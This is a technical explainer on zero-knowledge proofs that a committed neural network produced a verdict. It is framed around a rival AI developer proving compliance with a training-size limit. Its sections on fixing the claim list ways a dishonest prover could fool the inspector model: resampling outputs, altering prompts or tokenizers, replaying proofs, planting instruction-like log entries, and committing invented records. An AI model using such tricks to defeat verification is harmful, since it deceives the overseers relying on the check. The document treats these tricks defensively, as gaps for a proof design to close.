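# Zero-knowledge proofs that a verdict came from a committed neural network

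## What a proof of inference is and when two rivals would use one

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is cryptographic evidence that a particular neural network, fixed in advance, produced a particular output. The person who makes it can keep the network, its input or both secret from the person who checks the proof. Cryptographers have built such proofs mostly for customers of AI companies, who send questions to a remote computer and cannot see which model produced the answer. Two parties that distrust each other could also use these proofs for inspection, which is a harder application.

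In a hypothetical case, two rival AI developers, A and B, have promised each other not to train a model above a certain size. The evidence of whether A has kept this promise is in A's own records, which consist of plans, messages between engineers and logs of computing jobs. A will not show B these records because they are full of trade secrets, and B will not take A's word for what they contain. They agree on an *inspector model*, a neural network that reads the records and returns one of two verdicts, "violation" or "no violation". B must learn only the verdict, and must be sure that the agreed model produced it. A is the *inspected party* and B is the *checking party*.

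Whoever runs the inspector model sees the records. If B runs it, B learns A's secrets. If A runs it, A can secretly use a different model, or report "no violation" without running one at all. A neutral host would solve this problem if A and B could find one they both trusted with the records. With a proof of inference, they do not need a host. A runs the model on its own machines, and B gets a reason to believe the result that does not depend on A's honesty.

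Making such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so rivals would want one only under fairly narrow conditions. Applying the rule must require reading and judgement. If a short conventional program could apply it, for example by adding up chip-hours, A could prove that it ran that program with much less computing. The two sides must also lack an easier source of trust, such as a chip maker whose signed statements about what code a chip is running they both accept.

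### The terms, as they apply to A and B

*Inference* means running a trained network on an input, in this case running the inspector model on A's records. A network's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine the network's output, so different weights would make a different inspector. A is the *prover*, who makes the proof, and B is the *verifier*, who checks it. A *commitment* is a short published value that fixes a large or secret object. Once A has published a commitment to its records, it cannot swap in more innocuous ones without B noticing. The *witness* is the secret data that make the claim true, in this case A's records and all the intermediate numbers the network computes from them.

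*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) writes the computation as *y* = *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is whatever both parties may see, *w* is whatever only the prover may see, and *y* is the output. In the inspection case, *y* is the verdict and *w* contains the records. The weights can be part of *x* if both sides know them, so *w* need not stand for weights. A proves that it knows some *w* for which the equation holds, without showing *w* to B.

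One property a usable proof system needs is *completeness*, which means that if A ran the agreed model as promised, B's check accepts the proof. This matters to A because B would probably take a missing proof as a sign of guilt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for commercial model services, sets a target that an honest service should fail to produce a proof for at most about one response in a million, even when somebody has written the prompt to cause trouble.

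*Soundness* means that A has only a negligible chance of producing a proof of "no violation" that B accepts if the agreed model did not return that verdict. For *NanoZK* (2026), a proof system for language models, the stated chance is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. Such guarantees depend on assumptions. Kang and colleagues, for example, assume that the prover has limited computing power and that nobody can find two inputs for which the hash function (which reduces data of any length to a short value) gives the same result.

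*Knowledge soundness* is stricter. A must actually hold records that match the commitment and lead the inspector model to the stated verdict. A hash is much shorter than the records, so an enormous number of possible record sets share the same hash, even though nobody can find two of them. The inspector would very probably pass at least one of these sets. If so, the bare claim that such records exist is true whatever A has done, and B would learn nothing from a proof of it. Song requires knowledge soundness for a similar reason, because a commercial provider claims to hold a record of the right computation.

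*Zero knowledge* means that B learns the verdict and nothing else about the records. Cryptographers make this precise with a *simulator*, a hypothetical program that is given only what B may see and must produce a fake proof that B could not tell from a real one. If such a program exists, the real proof carries no information beyond what B was already entitled to know. The standard is demanding in practice. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about the training of language models, the auditor is entitled to one number. The weights, the training data and every intermediate value stay hidden. Even a small constant inside one of the network's functions is hidden, because it depends on the data. The architecture, the test sequences and the number formats are public.

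Zero knowledge covers only the proof itself. If longer records produced longer proofs, B could estimate how much A had written down. Song therefore requires that a proof's size, its arrival time and any failure to produce it should not depend on secrets, whereas Kang and colleagues leave such side channels out of their security model. The verdict also reveals information. One bit about all of A's records gives little away, but if B could demand a fresh verdict for each department and each month, the answers would together give B a rough picture of A's business. The cryptography does not limit the questions, so A and B have to agree on how many B may ask and what they may cover.

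### The life of one proof

The steps below follow the inspection case and include details of FlashProve for comparison. FlashProve is a prototype for commercial language models that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and academic and industry partners released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic sequence, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

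1. *Commit.* A and B fix the inspector's weights in one commitment, and A fixes its records in another. A setup program also turns the description of the computation into two public keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them, as Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, explain. The commitment to the weights can serve many times over. A FlashProve client downloads it once, a file of 6.5 MB, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

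2. *Run.* A runs the inspector model on the records, on its own machines, and obtains the verdict. The proof has to account for the steps in between, so A needs the intermediate values as well as the result.

3. *Prove.* A gives the proving program the public values and the witness. The program returns a proof that the verdict follows from the committed weights and the committed records. Nearly all the cost of the procedure falls here.

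4. *Send.* A sends B the verdict and the proof. Most current systems produce a *zkSNARK*, a short zero-knowledge proof that the prover sends once and the verifier checks without further exchange. A third party can therefore settle a dispute later without having taken part, which Kang and colleagues count as a main advantage. There is a price for this convenience: B can pass the proof on, so it has to keep A's secrets from everybody who ever holds a copy.

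5. *Check.* B runs the checking program on the commitments, the verdict and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects. B needs no access to the records. Checking is usually much cheaper than proving, and for a FlashProve response it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

A rejection at the last step leaves B without any verdict, which is different from a finding of "violation". The agreement between the two has to specify what happens then.

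### From small pictures to large language models

Peng and colleagues begin their survey with work from June 2017. The early systems proved the outputs of networks that classified very small images, typically handwritten digits from MNIST or thumbnail photographs from CIFAR-10. In 2022 Kang and colleagues produced the first such proof for a network that classifies full-resolution photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection. They used a version of MobileNet v2, a compact network, whose five best guesses included the right label 79% of the time. Their proof software was written for general computation, whereas several earlier groups had designed protocols specifically for neural networks.

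Language models came next, though accounts differ on how much the first systems proved. *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025) describes zkLLM, a 2024 system, as aiming to verify the entire inference process. *zkGPT* followed in 2025 with a proof of inference for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in under 25 seconds. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) write that zkLLM covered only particular components and that zkGPT was a partial implementation for a single token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step. They present their own system as the first to prove every token of a response efficiently, for GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3.

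The disagreement matters for the inspection case. An inspector that immediately outputs one word needs a proof for only one generated token, but if it first reasons in writing, as strong models now usually do, the proof must cover the whole chain of reasoning. Otherwise B cannot know that the final word followed from that reasoning.

Other groups extended these proofs to more kinds of model and to larger ones. *ZKTorch* (2025) presents a compiler that turns many kinds of model into provable form, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of a DeepSeek language model. FlashProve applied the technique to Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Given this progress since the MobileNet proofs of 2022, it is reasonable to plan for an inspector model that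 can read engineers' messages.

### Who hides what from whom

Almost all of this work was designed for a company serving a customer. The customer writes the input and so knows it, but the company keeps its weights secret because they cost a great deal to produce. In the standard workflow that Peng and colleagues set out, the input and output are public and the weights are part of the private witness. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* applies the same division to published test scores, keeping the weights private and the test inputs public.

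Inspection reverses this arrangement. The input is A's records, which B must not see, and both sides may know the weights, since they chose the inspector together. The leading systems compare as follows.

| System | Whom it should convince | What it hides from them |
|---|---|---|
| Image-model proofs of Kang and colleagues | Customers of a model, or people requesting documents | Weights, input or both, by choice |
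| zkLLM | Users of a model owner's outputs | Weights |
| *ZKTorch* | Users of a privately owned model | Weights |
| ZK-DeepSeek | Users of a model whose owner keeps it closed | Weights |
| *NanoZK* | Customers and outside auditors | Weights, intermediate values and, optionally, the input |
| DeepProve | Customers of an untrusted cloud service | Weights, according to its maker, Lagrange |
| FlashProve | Users who know the prompt and the reply | Weights |
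| FlashProve-Next | Clients who know the request and the visible reply | Weights, hidden prompts, hidden reasoning |

The optional setting in *NanoZK* comes closest to inspection among the language-model systems, but it hides the input only from the verifier. The prover sees the input unencrypted, as an ordinary cloud operator does. In the inspection case, only A is allowed to read the records, so A has to be the prover and needs a copy of the inspector's weights, even if B would rather keep them from A.

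Kang and colleagues explain why they did not rely on other branches of cryptography that can hide data even from the party doing the computing. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, does not show that the right computation was done. Secure multi-party computation splits the work among several parties so that none sees the others' inputs. Protecting it against participants who cheat took a lot of communication at the time: one example from a toy dataset could take 550 GB. That figure is old, from a 2021 study by Pentyala and colleagues that Kang and colleagues cite, but the distinction between hiding an input and proving a computation still holds.

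The mathematics allows the inspection arrangement. Kang and colleagues built circuits for hidden inputs with public weights, for public inputs with hidden weights, and for both hidden. They ran their tests on the last case because it is the hardest. They also sketched a protocol that is the nearest precedent for A and B. It covers lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests, in which one side must hand over every document that fits a description. The responder publishes hashes of its documents, and the requester supplies a model that recognises the relevant ones. The responder then runs the model, proves each result against the hashes, and hands over the documents that the model selected. Unlike that requester, B would receive only a verdict.

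The responder in the lawsuit could hash irrelevant files at the start, and Kang and colleagues state that their protocol gives no guarantee against this. A could likewise hash invented logs. A customer does not have this problem, because she typed the input herself and knows it is genuine.

### Signs of demand

No rivals are known to have used such a proof for inspection, so the evidence of demand comes from researchers and from companies' stated plans. On 17 May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held the AViD workshop on assurance and verification of AI development alongside a major computer-security conference. According to FAR.AI's account, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers came. Participants paid considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, because it seemed feasible with current methods and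 commercially useful. For instance, an auditor could confirm that the model in service is the one that outside evaluators had tested.

Some of the discussion came closer to the case of A and B. FAR.AI expects strong demand from developers and governments for ways to give each other credible evidence that they have limited high-risk work, if they ever agree on a slowdown. One speaker, Koen van der Veen of the non-profit OpenMined, described audits in which the developer does not share its model and the auditor does not share its test questions. Another topic, raised for future research, was how AI models could analyse confidential material and pass on only aggregated results, which is very close to the inspector model. The workshop's host wrote the report, so it probably presents the event favourably, but the host concedes that many of the approaches are not ready for use at scale.

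The companies mostly plan to prove which model is in service. Anthropic says one possible use of its proofs is checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports a version in which regulators would check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. B also wants to know what an approved model found in A's files.

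### Three questions for the checking party

Before B relies on a verdict of "no violation", it needs to know which model ran, on what input, and whether that model is any good. A valid proof shows which model ran, provided that the commitment really belongs to the agreed weights and the proof software has no exploitable flaw. It also shows that the verdict came from the records A committed to, but A may have left records out or made them up before committing. The proof does not show whether the model is any good, because even a model that misses every violation can produce a verdict with a valid proof.

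## Fixing the claim and committing to the weights

A and B have to agree on what counts as the model before a proof can show which model ran. The same weights can return a different verdict under a different prompt or a different rule for choosing the next word, so the two parties write out the whole claim as a mathematical relation and publish short values that fix its parts.

### The claim as a relation

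A *relation* is a set of conditions that link the public values to the witness. The inspection case has three:

1. Com(*W*, *r*₁) = *C*₁
2. Com(*x*, *r*₂) = *C*₂
3. *y* = *V*(*D*(*F*, *W*, *T*(*p*, *x*)))

| Symbol | Meaning | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | The inspector model's weights | A, and B too if they chose the model together |
| *x* | A's records | A only |
| Com | The procedure that turns data and a random number into a commitment | Both |
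| *r*₁, *r*₂ | The random numbers that go into the two commitments | A, and B for *r*₁ if the weights are shared |
| *C*₁, *C*₂ | The commitments to the weights and to the records | Both |
| *p* | The prompt, which states the agreed rule | Both |
| *T* | The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens | Both |
| *F* | The architecture, including its number format | Both |
| *D* | The decoding rule, which chooses the output tokens | Both |
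| *V* | The verdict format, which says how to read the output | Both |
| *y* | The verdict | Both |

Here *x* always means the records and *W* the weights, whereas in Kang and colleagues' formula *x* is whatever is public and *w* is whatever is secret.

The two commitment equations tie A to the weights and records it committed to, whether or not those records are genuine. The last equation, read from the inside out, describes the inspection. The tokenizer splits the prompt and the records into tokens. The architecture uses these tokens and the weights to compute a score for every possible next token. The decoding rule picks one and adds it to the text, and the scoring and picking repeat until a stopping rule applies. The verdict format then turns the finished text into "violation" or "no violation".

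The public values also include *N*, a random number that B picks afresh for each inspection and that does not appear in the equations. In a zkSNARK, no live verifier asks A unpredictable questions, so A computes the questions by hashing all the public values, including *N*. A proof made for one *N* therefore fails the check for any other.

### What to fix besides the weights

If the claim leaves any of the following unspecified, A can change the verdict while using exactly the committed weights, and B's program would still accept the resulting proof.

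| Part of the claim | What A could do if the claim left it open |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Skip layers, or shorten the stretch of text that the model can take into account, so that it misses the incriminating message |
| Number format | Round the weights in a way that tips close cases towards "no violation" |
| Tokenizer | Turn words that reveal a large training run into harmless tokens |
| Prompt | Ask about a size limit ten times the agreed one |
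| Decoding rule | Run the model many times and prove only the run that came out well |
| Verdict format | Count an unclear or unfinished answer as "no violation" |
| Fresh random value | Send last quarter's proof again |

The decoding rule is easy to overlook. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the inspector, reading A's records, answers "violation" 95% of the time. If A may supply the randomness, it can run the model 20 times in private, with a 64% chance of getting at least one "no violation" (1 − 0.95²⁰). The proof of that run would be valid. FlashProve-Next derives the randomness from a committed key and from random numbers supplied by both sides, but Song states that the design does not stop a provider from trying several values of its own number. A and B would do better to avoid randomness by always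 taking the highest-scoring token, with a fixed rule for ties. FlashProve's main test proved this kind of token choice, according to 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*.

Because A's engineers wrote the records, the tokenizer must prevent log entries from producing control tokens, which language models use to mark where instructions end and other text begins. Otherwise, an engineer could write an entry that the inspector takes for new instructions. In FlashProve-Next, control tokens can come only from the parts of the input set aside for them. Ordinary sentences in the records may still influence the model.

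Before A and B agree on a model, they should examine it in the number format that the proof uses. 孙 reports that FlashProve's developers converted a public version of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights into an integer model. Their proofs cover the integer version, whose answers can differ from the original's. If A and B test the original but commit to the integer version, their test results may not apply to the model they committed to.

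A fresh random value stops A from reusing an old proof, but A could still make a new proof about old records. The claim must therefore also state which commitment to the records is in force and which period it covers.

### Two existing specifications

FlashProve-Next and *ERC-7992*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, give examples of such lists. *ERC-7992* (Aryaethn, 2025) describes a public registry of models for use by *smart contracts*, which are programs that run on a blockchain. An owner registers a model and receives an identification number, and a contract can then check proofs against that entry.

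| Part of the claim | FlashProve-Next | ERC-7992 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Committed both as the raw bits in service and as the integers used in proofs | One hash, shared with the architecture |
| Architecture | Committed as a graph of operations | In the same hash, and in a hash of the circuit |
| Number format | Committed with the raw bits | No field of its own |
| Tokenizer | Committed | No field |
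| Prompt | Committed, in a part that can change separately | No field |
| Decoding rule | Committed, with its secret key and stopping rule | No field |
| Output format | Checked against a public schema at every token | Left for users to agree on |
| Protection against replay | One random number from each side | Recommended inside the input commitment |
| Proof software | Protocol version | Hash of the checking key, and an identifier for the proof system |

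FlashProve-Next hashes three commitments into one short value called *model_id*. The first is to the weights in the form that proofs use, the second is to the raw bits, and the third is to settings that change often, such as hidden prompts. When a provider rewrites its prompt, it replaces only the third commitment. The *model_id* still changes, so clients can tell that something changed, but not what.

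This split would help A and B if they renegotiated the rule, because they would not have to commit to the weights again. Other parts of the design do not fit their case. FlashProve-Next is designed for a checking party that has seen the request, so A and B would have to replace the request with a commitment to the records. It also checks only a random sample of the computation.

ERC-7992 is much shorter and leaves more for its users to decide. The draft doesn't require the circuit (the list of arithmetic steps that the proof covers) to include the tokenizer and the decoding rule, or the input commitment to include the prompt, though both are possible. Two parties could therefore fill in every field and still disagree about which question the model had answered. The draft does list the hash of the checking key, which matters because a key made for some other computation would let B's program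 accept proofs of the wrong claim.

The registry also lets a model's owner replace the entry behind an identification number. Aryaethn warns of this "drift" and advises users to record the hashes as well as the number. In an inspection, neither A nor B should be able to change the entry alone. The advice on replay also needs adjusting, because if A alone chooses the random value inside the input commitment, A can resubmit an old commitment with its old proof. B therefore has to choose the value or keep a list of values already used.

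### How a commitment works

A commitment must be *binding*, meaning that A cannot find a second set of data that fits the same published value. If the data are secret, the commitment must also be *hiding*, meaning that B cannot work out the data from the published value. A plain hash is binding, but it does not hide anything that B can guess. If A published the hash of a short log entry, B could hash every plausible entry until one matched. The usual remedy is to hash the data together with a long random number, called a *salt*. FlashProve-Next uses 256-bit salts, which are far too long to guess.

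The simplest commitment to a large object is a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree. A divides the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value is left. This value, the root, is the commitment. To open one block, A sends the block with the neighbouring hash at each level, and B recomputes the path up to the root. A tree over 400 billion individual weights has 39 levels, so with 32-byte hashes an opening takes about 1.2 kB.

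This is convenient for checking a few entries. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) record a model's intermediate values in such trees and open only the entries along randomly chosen paths through the network. Checking every entry this way is impractical for a large model. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion weights for each token, and separate openings for all of them would total roughly 21 terabytes.

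A *polynomial commitment* replaces these openings with a single one. It treats the weights as points on a curve. For example, the weights 3 and 5 define a straight line whose value is 3 at position 0 and 5 at position 1. At position 10, its value is 23. If A secretly changes the second weight from 5 to 6, the value at position 10 becomes 33. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a check at a random position will almost certainly expose the change.

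More weights need a polynomial of higher degree, but the reasoning is the same. With *n* weights, two different polynomials agree at no more than *n* − 1 positions. The proof does its arithmetic in a finite set of numbers called a finite field, and the chance of missing a change is at most (*n* − 1) divided by the size of the field. With 400 billion weights and a field of 2⁶⁴ numbers, the bound is about 1 in 46 million. That chance is too high when A can retry in private, so designers draw the position from a larger field or use polynomials in many variables, which have a lower degree. FlashProve-Next does both, with a field of about 2¹⁹² numbers. Protocols such as sumcheck then reduce a claim about a whole matrix multiplication to a claim about the committed polynomial at one random point.

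Polynomial commitments come in two main kinds. KZG commitments, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, are very short but depend on public parameters computed from a secret number, the *trapdoor*. Anyone who keeps the trapdoor can open a commitment to a false value. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a system for checking language models, makes a KZG commitment to the weights once, at registration, and reuses it for every request. Its prototype generates the parameters on the developers' own machine, which is good enough for measuring speed but not for security, as the paper notes. If A generated the parameters for an inspection, B would have no reason to believe any proof. The usual solution is a ceremony in which many people contribute to the secret number, so that nobody knows it unless all of them collude.

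The other kind uses only hash functions and has no trapdoor. FlashProve belongs here, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, passes on Anthropic's statement that this protects it against quantum computers as well. Song describes a construction of the same general kind in enough detail to follow:

1. The provider arranges the weights in rows and treats each row as a polynomial.

2. It evaluates each polynomial at four times as many positions as the row has numbers. Because of this stretching, known as Reed–Solomon encoding, two different rows disagree in at least three quarters of their positions.

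3. It salts and hashes each column of the stretched table and builds a hash tree over the columns. The root is the commitment.

4. For each response, the prover adds up the rows it used, each multiplied by a random number, and proves its claims about the weights from this one combined row.

5. Randomness outside the prover's control selects 123 columns, and the proof shows that the combined row matches the committed table in all of them.

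A false combined row has at most a 0.55 probability of passing at one column. This is the sum of 0.25 for chance agreement and 0.3 for columns that a dishonest provider might have filled in wrongly at the start. The probability of passing at 123 columns is at most 0.55¹²³, or about 10⁻³².

### The cost of checking the weights

Conditions 1 and 3 of the relation have to refer to the same *W*. Otherwise A could commit to the agreed inspector and run a different one. The obvious way to ensure this is to recompute the commitment inside the proof, which means proving a hash of every weight.

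This can take more computation than proving the inference. When a network produces one token, it uses each active weight in about one multiplication. A hash function needs much more arithmetic because it scrambles its input through many rounds. By Song's figures, one call to the hash function in FlashProve-Next's proofs takes a little over 100 nonlinear steps, and each call absorbs only a few numbers. The prover can spread this work over many tokens when the answer is long, but over far fewer when an inspector returns a one-word verdict.

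Cryptographers have reduced the computation required in several ways. A *commit-and-prove* system takes an existing commitment as part of the statement, so the prover does not have to rebuild it. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues designed *Artemis* to do this efficiently for machine learning and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

Another approach is to do the computationally heavy work on the weights only once. For each matrix multiplication in ZK-DeepSeek, the provable version of a DeepSeek model, the prover has to show that the input came from the previous step, that the product is right, and that the weights match their published hash. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* moves the check on the weights into a separate proof, which the prover can reuse for later inputs.

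FlashProve-Next also does work up front. Its provider publishes a *setup proof* showing that the committed table is properly encoded and that the integers used in proofs follow from the raw bits of the deployed weights. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, generating this proof took about an hour on a consumer graphics card, and checking it took about a minute on an ordinary processor. Later proofs access only the weights they need. The encoded table takes up 32 bytes per parameter, or 64 with the extra data for rounding errors, so a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick would need between 13 and 26 terabytes.

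### FlashProve's commitment and its limited number of uses

FlashProve's preparation takes about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, and Pogorelec reports that one preparation covers roughly 16 million requests. The provider keeps about 2.15 GB of prepared data. This is a small burden for an inspection, since A and B would do the preparation once and might use the result a few times a year.

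Press reports differ slightly on how much the client has to download. Razzaq gives about 6.5 MB, citing the performance guide in FlashProve's code repository. 孙 gives 6.24 MB, made up of the commitment, a proof about the preparation and a proof that links the two stages. Both are probably right, because if the smaller figure is in megabytes of 2²⁰ bytes, which programmers often use, it equals 6.54 million bytes.

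Song explains why hash-based commitments in general can safely support only a limited number of proofs. Every proof reveals a few positions of the stretched table, and the table stays the same from one proof to the next. Suppose that a row holds three secret numbers and that the provider has mixed in two random ones. Together they define a polynomial with five unknowns. Someone who has seen two positions has learned nothing about the secret numbers, but five positions are enough to solve for the whole row. If the provider mixes in *t* random numbers and each proof reveals *q* new positions, the secrets are safe for about *t*/*q* proofs. Adding new random masks in each proof does not help, because the verifier still has to read the old table.

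This is probably why FlashProve is limited to 16 million requests, since its commitment is hash-based. A provider that reaches the limit can commit again with new random numbers, but clients then need evidence that the weights haven't changed. FlashProve-Next avoids the limit by never publishing the table's contents. The prover opens the columns inside the proof, where nobody else can see them, but this requires extra hashing.

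The limit protects only secrecy. A proof made after the limit is reached would still be sound, but it might begin to leak the weights. If A and B both have the weights, there is no secret to protect and they can ignore the limit. The limit still matters for A's records if A commits to them with the same technique and B asks for many verdicts on the same records. A would then have to mix in enough random numbers at the start to cover every verdict it might ever have to provide.

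### Shared weights and secret weights

If A and B chose the inspector together, each can compute *C*₁ from its own copy of the weights, and they can compare the results. They need to agree on the encoding and on the random number *r*₁, or leave *r*₁ out. If the results match, B knows which network the commitment fixes. Because B already has the weights, the commitment has to be binding but doesn't have to be hiding.

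When the proof comes down to the value of the weight polynomial at one random point, B can compute this value from its own copy of the weights in about one pass, so A does not have to prove it. This is harder with a *mixture-of-experts* model, which runs only some of its sub-networks, or experts, for each token. Llama 4 Maverick chooses one of 128 experts in each of its mixture layers and also runs a shared one. In an inspection, this choice would depend on the records, so A would have to keep it secret. FlashProve hides which experts ran and still proves that the model chose them correctly.

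If the weights are secret, B can be sure only that the same network produced all the verdicts. B does not know what that network is, and A could have trained it to overlook violations. B would need an outside evaluator to test the model and confirm that the tested weights match *C*₁. B would also need something like Song's setup proof, because it could not check for itself that the commitment contains a usable set of weights. A and B have little reason to accept these complications if they can agree on a model that both may hold.

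### Hiding the architecture

Some providers would like to hide the architecture as well. Most proof systems, including FlashProve, reveal it because the checking program needs a description of the computation it is checking. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing schemes for convolutional networks, a common type of image model, disclose the number and order of the layers, the filter sizes and the connections that skip layers.

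Their system makes the architecture part of the committed data. The prover commits to a description of the network as a system of equations and adds a proof that the description is valid. This proof is needed because the verifier can no longer inspect the equations, and if they allowed more than one output for the same input, the prover could choose whichever it liked.

Hiding the architecture added fairly little proving time. On VGG16, an image-recognition network, proving 64 inputs together took 30% longer than with the best earlier system for such networks, which does not hide the architecture. It was still 2.3 times as fast as zkCNN, a system from 2021. Guo and colleagues worked only on convolutional networks, so the added time may be different for a language model. FlashProve-Next aims to hide a language model's depth and width, but it publishes upper limits on size and leaves fuller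 concealment between different architectures for later.

A hidden architecture would be a disadvantage for an inspection. B wants to know that the inspector reads all the records and has no component that switches it off when a certain phrase appears. An open architecture makes part of this easy to check.

### The complete claim for A and B

Suppose that A and B have agreed on an inspector whose weights both hold, and that B wants a verdict for the first quarter of the year. Before the inspection, they sign a specification that contains the architecture *F* with its integer number format, the tokenizer *T*, the prompt *p*, the decoding rule *D*, the verdict format *V* and the version of the proof software, including the hash of the checking key. The decoding rule is to take the highest-scoring token every time, up to a stated length. The verdict format accepts "violation" or "no violation"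 on the last line and treats anything else as no verdict. Both have computed *C*₁ from their own copies of the weights. A has published *C*₂ as the commitment to its records for the quarter, and B has then sent a fresh random number *N*. A's claim now reads:

> Under the signed specification, and for the public values *C*₁, *C*₂, *N* and *y* = "no violation", A knows records *x* and a random number *r*₂ such that Com(*x*, *r*₂) = *C*₂ and *V*(*D*(*F*, *W*, *T*(*p*, *x*))) = *y*, where *W* is the set of weights that *C*₁ fixes.

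## Turning the network into arithmetic that can be proved

A proof system handles only equations between numbers, so before A can prove its claim, programmers have to rewrite each step of the inspector model as equations that B can check without repeating the work or seeing the records. There is an efficient method for proving matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a language model's computation. Rounding, division and the choice between experts need other techniques. Rewriting the model also changes its numbers slightly, which can flip a close verdict.

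### Why proofs use a finite field

The check on the committed weights relied on the algebraic fact that two different lines meet in at most one point. Such facts hold only if the arithmetic follows the rules of algebra exactly. The arithmetic normally used to run a neural network breaks those rules because computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice changes nothing, but adding 8 once gives 1,010. In *Sable*, a proof system for language models, Solberg (2026) points out that a floating-point model's results can change with the software routine, the number of requests in a batch and the order of the additions.

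Arithmetic in a finite field involves no rounding. One such field consists of the integers from 0 to 100, with the result of every operation replaced by its remainder on division by 101. For example, 43 + 70 = 113 becomes 12. Division also works, because every number except 0 has an inverse. Since 2 × 51 = 102 becomes 1, 51 acts as one half. Every value fits in a fixed amount of storage, and the verifier can pick any of the 101 values with equal probability, which makes the chance of missing a false claim easy to calculate.

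The drawback is that 50 and 151 are the same number modulo 101. If a true result is too large for the field, a prover may be able to pass off a different result. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because numbers below it fit into 31 bits and computers handle them quickly. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach about 530 million, which still fits, but Solberg has to show for every equation in the system that neither side can exceed the prime. zkLLM and zkGPT use far larger fields, in which any intermediate value fits but each operation takes longer.

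### Turning fractions into integers

*Quantisation* stores a network's numbers with few bits, usually as integers. The simplest method divides every number in a matrix by the same scale and rounds the results to integers. For *b* bits, the scale is the largest absolute value in the matrix divided by 2^(*b*−1) − 1. If the largest weight is 0.8 and *b* is 8, the scale is 0.8/127, or about 0.0063. A weight of 0.5 becomes 79, which stands for 0.498.

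The weights are known in advance, so a program can quantise them once. The *activations*, the numbers the network computes from its input, change with every text. Developers usually run some sample texts, note the largest activation at each point in the network and use it to set the scale there. When the network multiplies two quantised numbers, their scales multiply too, so it has to divide the result to return it to the agreed scale. Many systems use powers of two as scales, so that this division only shifts binary digits.

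Proving the floating-point arithmetic itself is possible but extremely slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) compared integer and floating-point proofs on the seven weight matrices in one block of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 48 such blocks. For a single input token, the integer proofs took 95 seconds. The floating-point proofs would have taken about 34 hours, an estimate scaled up from eight output columns per matrix. At that rate, proving one token's pass through the whole model would take 67 days.

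### A matrix product checked by sumcheck

Suppose that one layer multiplies a matrix of activations, *H*, by a matrix of weights, *G*, and obtains the product *P*.

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *H* (activations) | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| *G* (weights) | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| *P* (product) | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

Sumcheck lets the verifier check *P* without multiplying the matrices. It starts by extending each matrix to positions that do not exist. If rows and columns carry the numbers 0 and 1, these formulas return the entries of the three matrices:

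- *H*(*x*, *k*) = 1 + 2*x* + *k*
- *G*(*k*, *y*) = 5 + 2*k* + *y*
- *P*(*x*, *y*) = 19 + 24*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*

For example, *P*(1, 1) = 50. The formulas also give values at positions outside the matrices, such as "row 3, column 5". The rule for multiplying matrices still holds there, so *P*(*x*, *y*) = *H*(*x*, 0)*G*(0, *y*) + *H*(*x*, 1)*G*(1, *y*) for all *x* and *y*. The check then runs as follows, modulo 101.

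1. Once the prover can no longer change the matrices, the verifier picks a random point, say (3, 5). The prover states the value of *P* there, which is 166, or 65 modulo 101.

2. The prover now has to show that *H*(3, 0)*G*(0, 5) + *H*(3, 1)*G*(1, 5) equals 65. It replaces the 0 and the 1 with a variable *t* and sends the polynomial (7 + *t*)(10 + 2*t*), multiplied out as 70 + 24*t* + 2*t*². The verifier computes its value at *t* = 0, which is 70, and at *t* = 1, which is 96. They add up to 166, or 65, as claimed.

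3. The verifier picks a random *t*, say 4, where the polynomial equals 198, or 97. This has to match the product of *H*(3, 4) = 11 and *G*(4, 5) = 18, and it does. The prover obtains the 18 by opening the commitment to the weights at that point.

The 11 is a statement about the activations, which an earlier step produced, so it becomes the starting claim for checking that step. The proof works backwards through the network in this way, from the verdict to the input.

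Suppose the prover changes the last entry of *P* from 50 to 51. The formula for *P* gains an extra *xy*, and its value at (3, 5) rises to 181, or 80. The honest polynomial still adds up to 65, so the verifier rejects it. The prover could instead send 70 + 39*t* + 2*t*², which adds up to 80 and passes the second step. But at *t* = 4 this polynomial equals 258, or 56, while 11 × 18 gives 97, so the verifier rejects the claim.

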